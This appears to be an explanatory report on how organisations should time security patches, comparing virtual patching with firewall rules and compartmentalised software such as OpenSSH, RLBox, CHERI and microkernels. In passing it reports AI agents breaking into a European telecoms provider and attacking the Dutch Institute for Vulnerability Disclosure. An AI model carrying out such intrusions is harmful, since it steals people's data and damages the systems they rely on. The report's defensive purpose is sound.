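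Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also changed its advice in 2026. In May it told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates for flaws that AI has helped people find, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the agency wants them to start with systems at the edge of their networks and work inwards.

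The NCSC's general rule is to "update by default", automatically and without restarts where possible. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* adds that the NCSC makes an exception for safety-critical systems and wants organisations to patch immediately when attackers are using a critical flaw. The NCSC also advises organisations to replace technology that no longer gets updates or bring it back into support. The American directive instead sorts vulnerabilities first and requires fast patching for a few.

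### Installing at once or after a short delay

When PHP's patches came out on 21 October, US agencies including the NSA and FBI told organisations to update immediately or take their systems offline, according to DiMolfetta's *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI* (2026). This advice was sound because millions of systems were exposed and attack attempts surged after the release. The fix had also taken ten weeks to prepare, so there was less reason to distrust it than most emergency patches. There was more reason to distrust PaperCut's first emergency patch, but customers who installed it on the first day could still install its replacement a few hours later. An incomplete early patch rarely leaves users worse off than no patch, provided they keep watching for the next one.

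A short delay is easiest to justify for the large majority of vulnerabilities that attackers never use, but nobody knows in advance which those are. CISA says that a deadline can change with the facts, and a flaw that could have waited for the next upgrade becomes urgent once attackers start using it. If AI lets attackers start sooner, organisations will have less time to react.

A flaw does not become harmless with age. A fix for a flaw in BroadWorks had been available since August when an AI agent used the flaw to get into a European telecoms provider. Over two weeks, the agent copied thousands of billing and device records, The Hacker News reports. The agent could also exploit a list of other known vulnerabilities, the oldest from 2013. Leaving a patch uninstalled for years because it might break something is very hard to defend when an attacker can have software try every old flaw on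 the list.

If an organisation delays a patch, it is better to run it on a small group of machines from the day of release before installing it on the rest. Abbasi writes that the organisations with the best record don't wait for CISA to list a vulnerability before they commit to patching it. Most organisations do wait. In 2025, organisations in the Qualys data had repaired only 12.1% of KEV instances before the listing, down from 16.6%. Those that wait begin testing when the patch is already urgent, and three days may not be enough to test it properly.

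陳 notes that an agency unable to install a patch in three days can disable the affected product or disconnect it from the internet. Disconnecting it can also move a vulnerability into a group with a later deadline, which gives staff time to test the patch. But a hospital's patient portal or a city's payment system is of little use offline, so its owner may need a way to block the attack while the system keeps running.

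## Can virtual patching buy time for a sound fix?

Virtual patching can block many attacks that arrive over a network while developers write a fix and users test it. For several major flaws of 2025 and 2026, a filtering rule was ready before the public knew of the flaw. But some products block far more attacks than others, and a rushed firewall change can cause an outage, as a rushed patch can.

### Where the block sits

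A web application firewall (WAF) checks each request to a website before the site receives it. *Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications* (2018) describes how owners who can't fix a site's code can use a WAF called ModSecurity to block suspicious requests. An intrusion-prevention system does a similar job for network traffic in general by comparing it with signatures, which are patterns found in known attacks.

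Administrators can also switch off the vulnerable feature. The flawed code then never runs, so no filter has to recognise the attack, but users lose the feature. Many programs have no setting that turns off the vulnerable code. *Talos* (2017) describes a system that automatically adds such switches to programs. In tests on five Linux server programs, the switches could neutralise 75.1% of potential vulnerabilities, 2.1 times as many as the programs' own settings.

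Vendors sometimes issue a temporary workaround while they prepare the fix, as the developers of the teaching platform Chamilo did for CVE-2023-4226. The flaw let attackers upload harmful files, which could then run commands on the server or plant scripts in its web pages. According to Qi and colleagues, the developers first changed the web server's settings so that it stopped answering direct requests for files in the upload folder and sent browsers instructions that limited how they handled risky files.

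Chamilo still accepted harmful files, but attackers could no longer open them directly from that folder. The full fix came 16 days later and changed the upload code to filter out dangerous files as they arrived. Changing that code can affect every course that relies on uploads, so it made sense to spend longer on it than on the folder block, which was quick to write and easy to check.

Only 16 of the 1,646 multi-patch records that Qi and colleagues examined contain a workaround followed by a full fix. Workarounds are probably much more common, because the records list only code changes, and a vendor can instead offer a workaround by describing a setting in its advisory. Qi and colleagues write that workarounds tend to interfere less with a program's main functions than full fixes do, and so are less likely to introduce new faults. They can still disrupt normal use, for example by blocking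 a function that other programs need.

### How soon rules appear

For the most serious flaws, a large firewall company can have a rule ready within hours. In June 2022, Cloudflare had rules running worldwide 3 hours and 38 minutes after the makers of Confluence, a program for sharing documents within a company, published an advisory.

Advance notice can remove even that delay. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) dates its first rule for the React flaw to 2 December 2025, the day before the developers disclosed it. The rule had a generic name at first, and Cloudflare added the CVE number after disclosure. Molteni, Choi and colleagues explain in *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities* that in July 2026 the WordPress security team told Cloudflare about two flaws before publishing them, so that Cloudflare could prepare rules. Cloudflare also had rules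 for PHP2Shell in place before its disclosure on 21 October (Cloudflare, 2026).

These are a vendor's accounts of its own work on famous flaws. *The CVE Wayback Machine* (Pauley, Barford and McDaniel, 2023) provides independent evidence on 63 vulnerabilities. From March 2021 to March 2023, the researchers ran about 300 cloud servers at a time, constantly changing their addresses, and recorded the attacks that reached them. They then looked up when the network company Cisco had published a signature for each vulnerability.

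For 56% of the vulnerabilities, the signature came before the first recorded attack. Only eight (13%) had a signature before the flaw was public, and in five of those cases an affiliate of the signature vendor had discovered the flaw. Pauley and colleagues therefore want software makers to tell signature writers about flaws before disclosing them publicly. They estimate that the 56% would have been about 65% if every signature Cisco released within 30 days of disclosure had come out on disclosure day.

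The result looks much better when Pauley and colleagues count attacks instead of vulnerabilities. About 95% of the 146,000 recorded attacks came after a signature existed, because a signature that is too late for the first attack can still be in time for thousands of later ones. But this assumes everyone installs signatures immediately, and non-commercial users received them 30 days late. The researchers also used the signatures to recognise the attacks, so their count leaves out any attack the signatures missed. The 95% figure therefore measures how often signatures were available in time and can't be used to work out how many attacks they would have stopped.

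Vendors may take much longer to publish rules for less prominent flaws. BetaNews' *Over half of public vulnerabilities bypass web application firewalls* reports that leading vendors take an average of 41 days to publish a rule for a specific CVE. That figure comes from Miggo, a security company that promotes AI-tailored rules as the answer.

Advance notice also adds risk, because each company told about a flaw early could leak it. And it doesn't help if attackers already know about the flaw. Amazon recorded the first attempt on the PHP2Shell flaws four days before disclosure, so a rule released on disclosure day would have come too late to stop it.

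### How many attacks the rules stop

CyberRatings.org, a non-profit testing organisation, tested ten cloud firewalls at its own expense in early 2025. It used more than 2,000 exploits for known vulnerabilities, then 2,500 attacks disguised in various ways. The table gives six of the results from CyberScoop's *Independent tests show why orgs should use third-party cloud security services*.

| Firewall | Known exploits blocked | Score against disguised attacks |
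| --- | --- | --- |
| Check Point | 100% | 100% |
| Forcepoint | 97.63% | 99% |
| Google Cloud | 96.6% | 0% |
| Cisco | 90.68% | 59% |
| Microsoft Azure | 55.28% | 78% |
| Amazon Web Services | 0.59% | 0% |

Google's firewall blocked nearly all of the exploits in their usual form but scored zero once the testers disguised them. A high block rate against published exploits is therefore weak evidence that a firewall will stop an attacker who varies them. Vikram Phatak, the head of CyberRatings.org, called the exercise an "open-book test" because vendors had had plenty of time to write rules for these vulnerabilities. Firewalls may do worse against newly disclosed flaws.

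Other tests also show large differences, but the companies reporting them have a commercial interest in the results. Palo Alto Networks reports that its own product came first in a 2026 SecureIQLab test with 99.07%, compared with an average score of 64.55%. Miggo found that 52% of more than 360 vulnerabilities got past leading WAFs.

Even an imperfect rule can change the best time to install a patch. In the invented example of a patch with a 10% chance of breaking something, an organisation with a 0.5% daily chance of a break-in should install it at once. A rule that stops four out of five break-ins lowers that daily chance to 0.1% and moves the best day to install to day 7, which gives the organisation a week for testing. But if attackers find a way past the rule on day 3, the daily chance goes back up, and the organisation should stop waiting.

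### False alarms

A rule that blocks attacks may also block customers. According to the 2018 paper, if nobody adjusts ModSecurity's rules to the website they protect, they can cause so many false alarms that the firewall itself amounts to a denial of service.

*Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) shows that wide coverage can come with false alarms. It describes Encore, a system that turns published demonstrations of attacks into rules for finding signs of those attacks in a company's logs. Encore's rules found 43 of 45 vulnerabilities, but they found evidence of the exploit itself for only 12. The other 31 depended on broader rules about which part of a site someone had contacted. In a test on the programs affected by three of the vulnerabilities, these broader rules flagged 27 of 736 harmless requests (3.7%), the same 27 that a set of commercial rules flagged.

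An analyst searching old logs can dismiss 27 false alarms, but a firewall using the same rules would have blocked those legitimate requests, nearly disabling the feature.

Some rules list what a site accepts instead of listing known attacks. *WAPP* (2026) describes a system that learns such rules from a site's normal traffic. Its statistical method raised false alarms mostly in fields where people type a lot of punctuation, such as comments. A language model given the same traffic wrote rules whose false-alarm rate was about 30 percentage points lower. But six of the seven statistical rules rejected unexpected extra fields, while none of the model's rules did, and the researchers kept the statistical method as the default.

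AI is also writing rules for known flaws, because there are now too many for people to cover by hand. *RuleForge* (2026) describes Amazon's system for producing detection rules. For each vulnerability it writes five candidates, and each has to pass five checks:

1. It must classify at least eight of ten made-up requests correctly.
2. A language model scores how well it separates attacks from normal use.
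3. It must match between 10 and 500 of five billion records of real traffic.
4. Amazon compares the sources of the matching requests with lists of suspicious addresses.
5. A security engineer reviews the rule.

A good rule needs testing and human review, as a patch does, so a surge in new vulnerabilities can also overload the people who write rules.

### Attacks that get past or around a rule

A rule that lists bad inputs fails the same way Roundcube's repeated fixes did, by leaving something off the list. Pauley and colleagues found that attacks on Log4Shell grew more sophisticated in the days after disclosure and that signature writers had to keep adding to their first signatures. Broader signatures would have caught more variants but raised more false alarms.

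After the React disclosure, Vercel, which makes the React-based framework Next.js, paid outsiders to find such gaps. CyberScoop reports that it offered $50,000 for each new way past its firewall and paid $1 million for 20 of them. According to Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025), the company updated its firewall 20 times in 48 hours and blocked more than six million attack attempts over the following weeks.

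Virtual patching let Vercel correct its rules centrally, without waiting for customers to install anything. But the first version had at least 20 gaps, and few companies can pay 116 researchers to look for them. If a customer had relied on the first version and put off the update, an attacker could have found one of those gaps before the researchers did.

A web firewall can block only attacks in traffic it can inspect. Cloudflare's WordPress rules cover only sites whose traffic passes through Cloudflare. Azure's firewall scored 0% overall in the CyberRatings.org test because it could not inspect HTTPS, the encrypted connections that most websites use. A web firewall also does little against a flaw like Copy Fail, which attackers exploit from an account on the machine itself.

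Temporary rules can easily become permanent, because the patch seems less urgent once a rule is blocking attacks. It is hard to establish how often this happens. Keeping an old rule can be useful. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company's earlier React rules already covered some newly disclosed flaws. The danger is in keeping the rule and never installing the fix. Pauley and colleagues saw attacks on the same vulnerabilities continue for months or years after disclosure, and in that time a rule can stop working if someone changes the network or moves the website. Qi and colleagues point out that users who keep a workaround after installing the fix may also put up with its restrictions for no benefit.

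### The Cloudflare outage of 5 December 2025

Pauley and colleagues write that organisations can adopt new signatures "more quickly and confidently" than software updates. But firewall changes can also go badly wrong, as happened at Cloudflare two days after the React disclosure. Cloudflare (2025) describes two changes made that day.

Cloudflare made the first change so that its firewall would examine more of each request and the React rule would protect as many customers as possible. It rolled this change out in stages. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the new setting. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers decided to turn it off.

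They made this second change through a system that updates every server within seconds. They used a standard command for disabling a malfunctioning rule, but nobody had ever applied it to this type of rule. The command triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. For about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, affected websites returned error messages instead of pages. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

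The failure hit customers on Cloudflare's older software who had its managed firewall rules switched on. Customers without those rules stayed online, so for 25 minutes some of those using the protection might have been better off without it. But an attacker exploiting the React flaw could have done far more lasting damage.

The React rule worked, and the staged change did not cause the outage. The engineers followed their written procedure. They considered turning off a test tool too minor to roll out in stages, an easy mistake in an emergency. Cloudflare had a longer outage on 18 November, also after a security-related change reached its whole network, and had not yet finished the safeguards it planned afterward.

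Those safeguards include checking server health as a change spreads and rolling back quickly. Cloudflare also plans to let traffic through unchecked when a configuration file is faulty, instead of returning errors. This would keep websites running but remove the firewall's protection while the fault lasts. Customers of some services will probably be able to choose which risk they prefer.

### Patching or mitigation?

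In November 2026 Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, told a conference in Dublin that organisations "can't patch their way out of AI", as Coker (2026) reports in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*. O'Brien pointed out that the first reported attempts to exploit PHP2Shell came within 19 minutes of its disclosure. According to the Zero Day Clock, the average time from disclosure to attack was one day in 2026 and is projected to be one minute in 2027. O'Brien advises organisations to measure their average time to mitigate a flaw, which means to limit the harm it can do, instead of their average time to patch it.

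The one-minute forecast is an extrapolation, and averages of this kind have been poor guides to how long people have to install a patch. But if it came true, most virtual patching would also be too slow, because nobody can write, test and distribute a new rule in a minute. Only rules prepared before disclosure would help.

Firewall companies themselves say that a rule doesn't replace a patch. When the React flaw became public, Cloudflare urged customers to update immediately even though its firewall was designed to stop the exploit. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell Virtual Patching* (2026) offers rules for sites that need time to test an upgrade or whose hosting provider hasn't supplied one, but calls updating PHP "essential". *PHP2Shell: buy time with a WAF, then patch the servers* (Fodor, 2026), from the firewall vendor Traefik, gives the same advice in its title. These companies would gain from telling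 customers that a firewall is enough, so their advice to patch anyway has some credibility.

They are right that the flaw remains until someone fixes it. An organisation that measured only its time to mitigate could report success within an hour and still be running the vulnerable code years later. It would do better to record its time to patch as well, and to set a date by which the patch has to replace the rule.

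O'Brien's list of measures goes beyond virtual patching to include blocking suspicious behaviour, allowing only approved programs to run, and giving each AI agent and access token as few rights as possible. Organisations can put these in place before they hear of a vulnerability. They matter most once an attacker is inside, when people are often slow to respond. O'Brien cited a September attack by AI agents on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure. The institute detected it after 19 minutes, but took another 19 hours to begin its response and nine more to contain the attack. A filtering rule can't stop an intruder who has already got past it, but tight limits on rights can still restrict what the intruder reaches during those 28 hours.

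## Can compartmentalised software make a late or faulty patch matter less?

Compartmentalisation can greatly reduce the harm from a patch that arrives late or fails to fix the vulnerability. An attacker who takes over a component with few rights gains little, so its owner has time to test the patch properly before installing it. Compartmentalisation helps less when a patch breaks a feature people need.

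Compartmentalisation mainly reduces the cost of a break-in, whereas a filtering rule makes one less likely. In the invented example of when to install a patch, a 0.5% daily chance of a $100,000 break-in means that each day of waiting costs $500 on average. If compartments cut the cost of a break-in to $20,000, the daily cost of waiting falls to $100, and the best day to install the patch moves from day 0 to day 7.

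Compartments can also contain some faults in patches. If the code that read CrowdStrike's faulty file had run in its own compartment instead of inside the Windows kernel, the computers would probably have kept working, though without CrowdStrike's protection. But a compartment would not have helped the people whose VPN stopped working after the tun fix, because the fix broke the feature itself.

### Dividing a program

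OpenSSH, which people use for remote login, needs root privileges for some of its work, so a flaw almost anywhere in it could give an attacker control of the machine. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe splitting it into two processes that the operating system keeps apart. One has no special privileges and handles everything that arrives from the network. The other, called the monitor, does the few jobs that need root.

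The process without rights must send the monitor a request for anything it can't do itself. The monitor accepts a short list of requests, most of them only at certain stages of a login, and shuts down if it receives an invalid one. It never hands over the server's secret key. If the other process needs a signature, the monitor signs the message and returns the signature.

This design is called privilege separation. To add it, the developers changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and wrote about 3,000 new ones. Afterwards, two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special rights. Provos and colleagues estimated from this that two thirds of new flaws would not give an attacker root access, but the estimate assumes flaws are spread evenly through the code.

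They also looked at five flaws that had let attackers become root, and found that the new design would have contained all five. One was in zlib, a compression library from another project, so even a perfect review of OpenSSH's own code would have missed it. Some of the flaws were discovered only after the developers had built the new design, so they can't have tailored the design to those flaws. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

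Web browsers use the same idea by displaying pages in a sandbox, a process with few rights, so that a malicious page can't easily install software on the computer. But one process often used to handle pages from several websites, and an attacker who took it over could steal data from all of them. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google gave each site its own process in Chrome, a change that took almost 450,000 lines of code.

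Site isolation also helped against Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors that let a program read memory it should not have access to. Browser makers could not remove those flaws by changing their own code, but isolation kept most sensitive data from other sites out of the attacker's process. Reis and colleagues note that operating systems and processors also needed protections.

Firefox's developers went on to isolate parts of the code within a single process. Browsers rely on dozens of outside libraries to handle images, sound and fonts, and in 2018 a contestant at a hacking competition used a flaw in an audio library to break into Firefox. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) presents RLBox, a tool that confines a library to its own region of memory. An attacker who took over an image library could then do little more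 than alter or leak images from the same site.

Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) announced that Firefox would isolate five libraries with RLBox. It said that even a zero-day in one of them should pose no threat to Firefox if the sandbox was built correctly. Mozilla added that RLBox reduced "the need for us to scramble" when other projects disclosed flaws in their libraries. Organisations under pressure to patch want this benefit, but Mozilla did not report how much longer it now spends on testing.

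This kind of sandbox suits only components that need few rights. Narayan and colleagues write that it would do little for a browser's JavaScript engine, since an attacker who controls the engine already controls the web page. All 18 Firefox flaws in Anthropic's exploit experiment were in the browser's JavaScript engine.

The table gives the overhead the developers measured. RLBox's developers tried enforcing the boundary in two ways, by adding checks to the library's code and by running the library in a separate process.

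| Design | What it isolates | Extra memory | Effect on speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege separation in OpenSSH | Code that handles network traffic | Not reported | No significant slowdown |
| Site isolation in Chrome | Each website | 9–13% | Pages load less than 2.25% more slowly |
| RLBox with added checks | Each library | 25%, only while content loads | Pages load 3% more slowly |
| RLBox with separate processes | Each library | 18%, only while content loads | Pages load 13% more slowly |

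These overheads are modest for a browser but can be higher elsewhere. When Narayan and colleagues used RLBox to isolate a text-formatting library in the Apache web server, the server handled 27% fewer requests per second.

### Boundaries in the processor

Programs find data in memory through pointers, numbers that give its location. In languages such as C, a faulty program can follow a pointer beyond the data it was meant to reach, and attackers often exploit such errors. CHERI, a set of additions to processors, attaches limits to each pointer. The processor checks these limits every time the program uses the pointer and blocks any access outside them. Developers can use the same limits to isolate whole components.

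CHERI would probably have contained the XFS flaw even after the incomplete first fix. A false count could still have got past the developers' check. The processor would then have stopped the kernel from writing outside the memory set aside for the list, though the machine might still have crashed.

In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (2020), Joly, ElSherei and Amar examined all the memory-safety flaws reported to Microsoft in 2019. They concluded that CHERI combined with other protections would have stopped at least two thirds of them. They also built several attacks that still worked on a system with CHERI.

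The result depends on cancelling old pointers, which is hard to do. When a program has finished with a piece of memory, pointers to it can remain, and attackers can exploit those too. The system has to search memory for these pointers and cancel them, which takes time. Microsoft (2022) estimated that CHERI's restrictions, with existing protections, would have stopped about 43% of the 2019 flaws, and that cancelling old pointers would raise this to almost 70%.

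*Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap for 439 flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels. CHERI would have blocked 61% of them if old pointers were cancelled and 35% if they were not. The lower figure is the realistic one for now, because the FreeBSD kernel adapted for CHERI does not cancel old pointers, and it is unclear whether any kernel could do so fast enough.

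Adapting existing code takes less work than rewriting it. Li and colleagues report that developers needed seven months to convert the core of the FreeBSD kernel, and that many device drivers needed only a couple of lines changed. But CHERI doubles the size of each pointer, from 64 to 128 bits on one processor, and an organisation can't add it to its existing computers with an update. Filardo, Laurie and colleagues (2024) name two industry processors with CHERI, Arm's Morello and Microsoft's CHERIoT.

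### Dividing the operating system

In Linux and Windows, file systems, device drivers and many other services run inside the kernel with full rights, so a flaw in any of them can expose the whole computer. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions in the kernel and runs the other services as separate processes. seL4, a well-known microkernel, has about 9,000 lines of code, compared with about 26 million in Linux in 2018. Its developers have proved mathematically that the code does what its specification requires.

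In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) examined all 115 Linux flaws rated critical (9.0 or higher out of 10) by late 2017. They judged how each would have affected a security-critical program if Linux had been built on a microkernel. Two of them judged every flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. They could not classify three of the flaws because they had too little information.

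| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share of 112 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The flaw could not harm the program | 33 | 29% |
| The same, but only with a mathematically proved kernel | 12 | 11% |
| An attacker could only disable a service | 19 | 17% |
| An attacker could still read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| No benefit | 5 | 4% |

Biggs and colleagues emphasise that 96% of the flaws would no longer have been critical. The 57% in the first three rows is a better guide to whether a patch can wait, because theft or alteration of data can still be an emergency. One of the five flaws with no benefit was in a touchscreen driver, which an attacker could use to replace the software that starts the phone before the kernel runs.

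The study favours microkernels in some ways. Heiser helped to create the seL4 microkernel, and the imagined program takes precautions that most real programs don't, such as encrypting files so that a hijacked file system can't read them. The selection also leaves out many important flaws. Copy Fail, with a score of 7.8, would not have qualified.

Another limitation of all these retrospective studies is that they count flaws found in undivided systems, whereas attackers facing a different design would look for different flaws. There is some evidence from real use, however. *SoK: Software Compartmentalization* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024) reports that sandboxes in OpenSSH and separate worker processes in the nginx web server have limited the damage from real flaws discovered after developers had divided the programs.

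### Copy Fail, containers and virtual machines

Many companies run programs in containers, which give each program its own view of the files and network on a shared machine. Containers take few resources to run because they share one kernel, but this also means a kernel flaw endangers all of them. The kernel flaw Copy Fail let an attacker alter the copies of files that the kernel keeps in memory. Docker, which makes widely used container software, explains that every container on the machine shares those copies, so the damage can spread beyond the container where the attack began.

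Docker offered settings that reduced the risk but called a kernel update "the correct fix". The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) told administrators to protect shared Linux machines and container hosts as soon as possible. For those machines, putting programs in separate containers gave administrators almost no extra time to test the patch.

E2B rents out isolated environments for running code and puts each one in its own small virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel. E2B says an attacker could use Copy Fail to become root inside one virtual machine but would need a second flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machines, to reach the host or another customer. E2B has an interest in making this claim, but its reasoning is sound because the altered files exist only in the memory of the attacker's own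 kernel.

Using separate virtual machines takes more memory and leaves more kernels to update. A virtual machine also doesn't protect its users from one another. If a university runs one virtual machine for 500 students, any of them could use Copy Fail to take control of it, so its patch is still urgent. A company that gives each customer a separate virtual machine has a stronger case for testing the patch for a few days before installing it.

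Network segmentation applies the same idea to groups of computers. An organisation divides its network and allows only necessary connections between the parts, so that someone who breaks into a print server can't go straight to the payroll system. This needs no changes to the programs, so it is a realistic option for old software that nobody can divide or patch. But staff have to find out which connections each system needs, and a rule that is too strict can interrupt work just as a bad patch can.

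In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker gained full control of the internal network at only 12 of the 395 identified organisations. Good segmentation may have protected some of the others, though the attacker may also have stopped before trying to take control. In the Cisco Expressway break-in, the attackers moved from internet-facing machines to internal ones.

### Memory-safe languages

Developers can also remove a class of flaw instead of containing it. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most errors in which a program uses memory it shouldn't. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, catches many of these errors before the software reaches users.

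Google has been writing more of Android's new code in Rust. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their falling share does not just reflect an increase in other flaws.

Vander Stoep puts the rate at 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, in about five million lines. People have also had longer to search the C and C++ code. But even if the Rust code had nine more undiscovered flaws, its rate would be 2 per million lines, still about 500 times lower.

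Google also reports that Android's engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Reviews of the Rust changes took about 25% less time. If the same were true of security fixes, developers could patch Rust code faster and with fewer faults.

However, the comparison covers all kinds of changes, so it may not hold for security fixes, which tend to be small. Google compared similar groups of developers, but C++ changes may more often involve old, tangled code, which would make them riskier in any language. As with OpenAI's Defense Factory, a low rollback rate is also weak evidence that fixes were complete.

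Rust would help most with fixes that introduce new memory errors, like the 2017 Linux fix that let the kernel release the same memory twice. It would do much less to prevent fixes that fail because a developer misunderstood the problem. Log4j is written in Java, which is also memory-safe, and its developers still released an incomplete fix for Log4Shell. Roundcube's repeated failures to block forbidden addresses were also logic errors.

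For existing C code, Rust may offer more protection than CHERI, but it requires far more rewriting. Li and colleagues applied both to flaws in Linux device drivers and estimated that Rust would have blocked 84% of them. They estimated that CHERI would have blocked 70% if old pointers were cancelled and 38% if they were not. Android's figures suggest that developers can benefit from Rust without rewriting everything, because Google concentrated on new code.

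### Old code, weak boundaries and chained attacks

Few programs are divided in this way. Lefeuvre and colleagues searched 1,520 popular packages for Debian, a Linux distribution, and found that fewer than 56 (under 4%) had compartments. Dividing a program takes expertise, and academics or security professionals had written most of the types of compartmentalised program in the study. Speed has also been an obstacle. In the 1990s Microsoft separated the graphics system from the rest of the Windows NT kernel, then reversed the change in version 4.0 because the separation slowed the system.

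Developers can add compartments to existing software, as they did with OpenSSH and Firefox. Lefeuvre and colleagues found more programs divided this way than designed with compartments from the start. But some of these changes caused regressions because the new limits blocked things the program needed to do. Dividing a program during an emergency could therefore cause the same harm as a rushed patch, so developers are better off doing it when there is no deadline.

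The boundaries between components can also have flaws. The trusted part of a program may accept data from a hijacked component without checking it, because the original developers never expected that component to be hostile. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (2022) reports 629 potential flaws of this kind. Some were in ordinary programs that had not been divided, because the search tool also tests what would go wrong if developers split such a program without adding checks.

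Narayan and colleagues made many such mistakes while converting Firefox, and discovered many of them only after building RLBox. The tool marks all data from a sandboxed library as untrusted, and the program won't compile until developers add the necessary checks. The checks can still be wrong, but reviewers can concentrate on them instead of reading the whole library.

AI might make this work easier. *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (Hu, Sun and Olivier, 2026) describes a system, still in development, that uses a language model to repair flaws at the boundaries between components. The paper reports that general models struggle with these repairs because their training data includes little compartmentalised software and they lack information about which component to trust. The system gives the model this information, then attacks each repair with automatically generated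 inputs and sends it back to the model if an attack works.

One of their examples is FFmpeg, a video-processing program, with its decoding library in a sandbox. A hijacked library could crash the main program by returning an empty pointer. The obvious fix, rejecting empty pointers, would be incomplete because the library could return a pointer to some other invalid location. Hu and colleagues had tested their system on only one flaw. It repairs boundaries that developers have already chosen, so developers must still decide how to divide an old program.

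Attackers can also combine flaws. Mozilla wrote in 2021 that attackers routinely used one flaw to take over a browser's sandboxed process and another to escape from it. A second barrier still makes an attack harder. If attackers have a working exploit for a component on 10% of days and for the boundary around it on 10% of days, and the two are independent, they have both on only 1% of days.

That advantage shrinks if an organisation delays both patches, since attackers can then study both fixes. The Windows exploits in Anthropic's experiment cost roughly $2,000 each, and many attackers could afford two at that price. Patches for components inside a compartment are the safest to delay, but only while the boundary itself is up to date. Patches for boundaries, such as the kernel under a set of containers, the software that runs virtual machines or the firewall between two networks, should come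 first.
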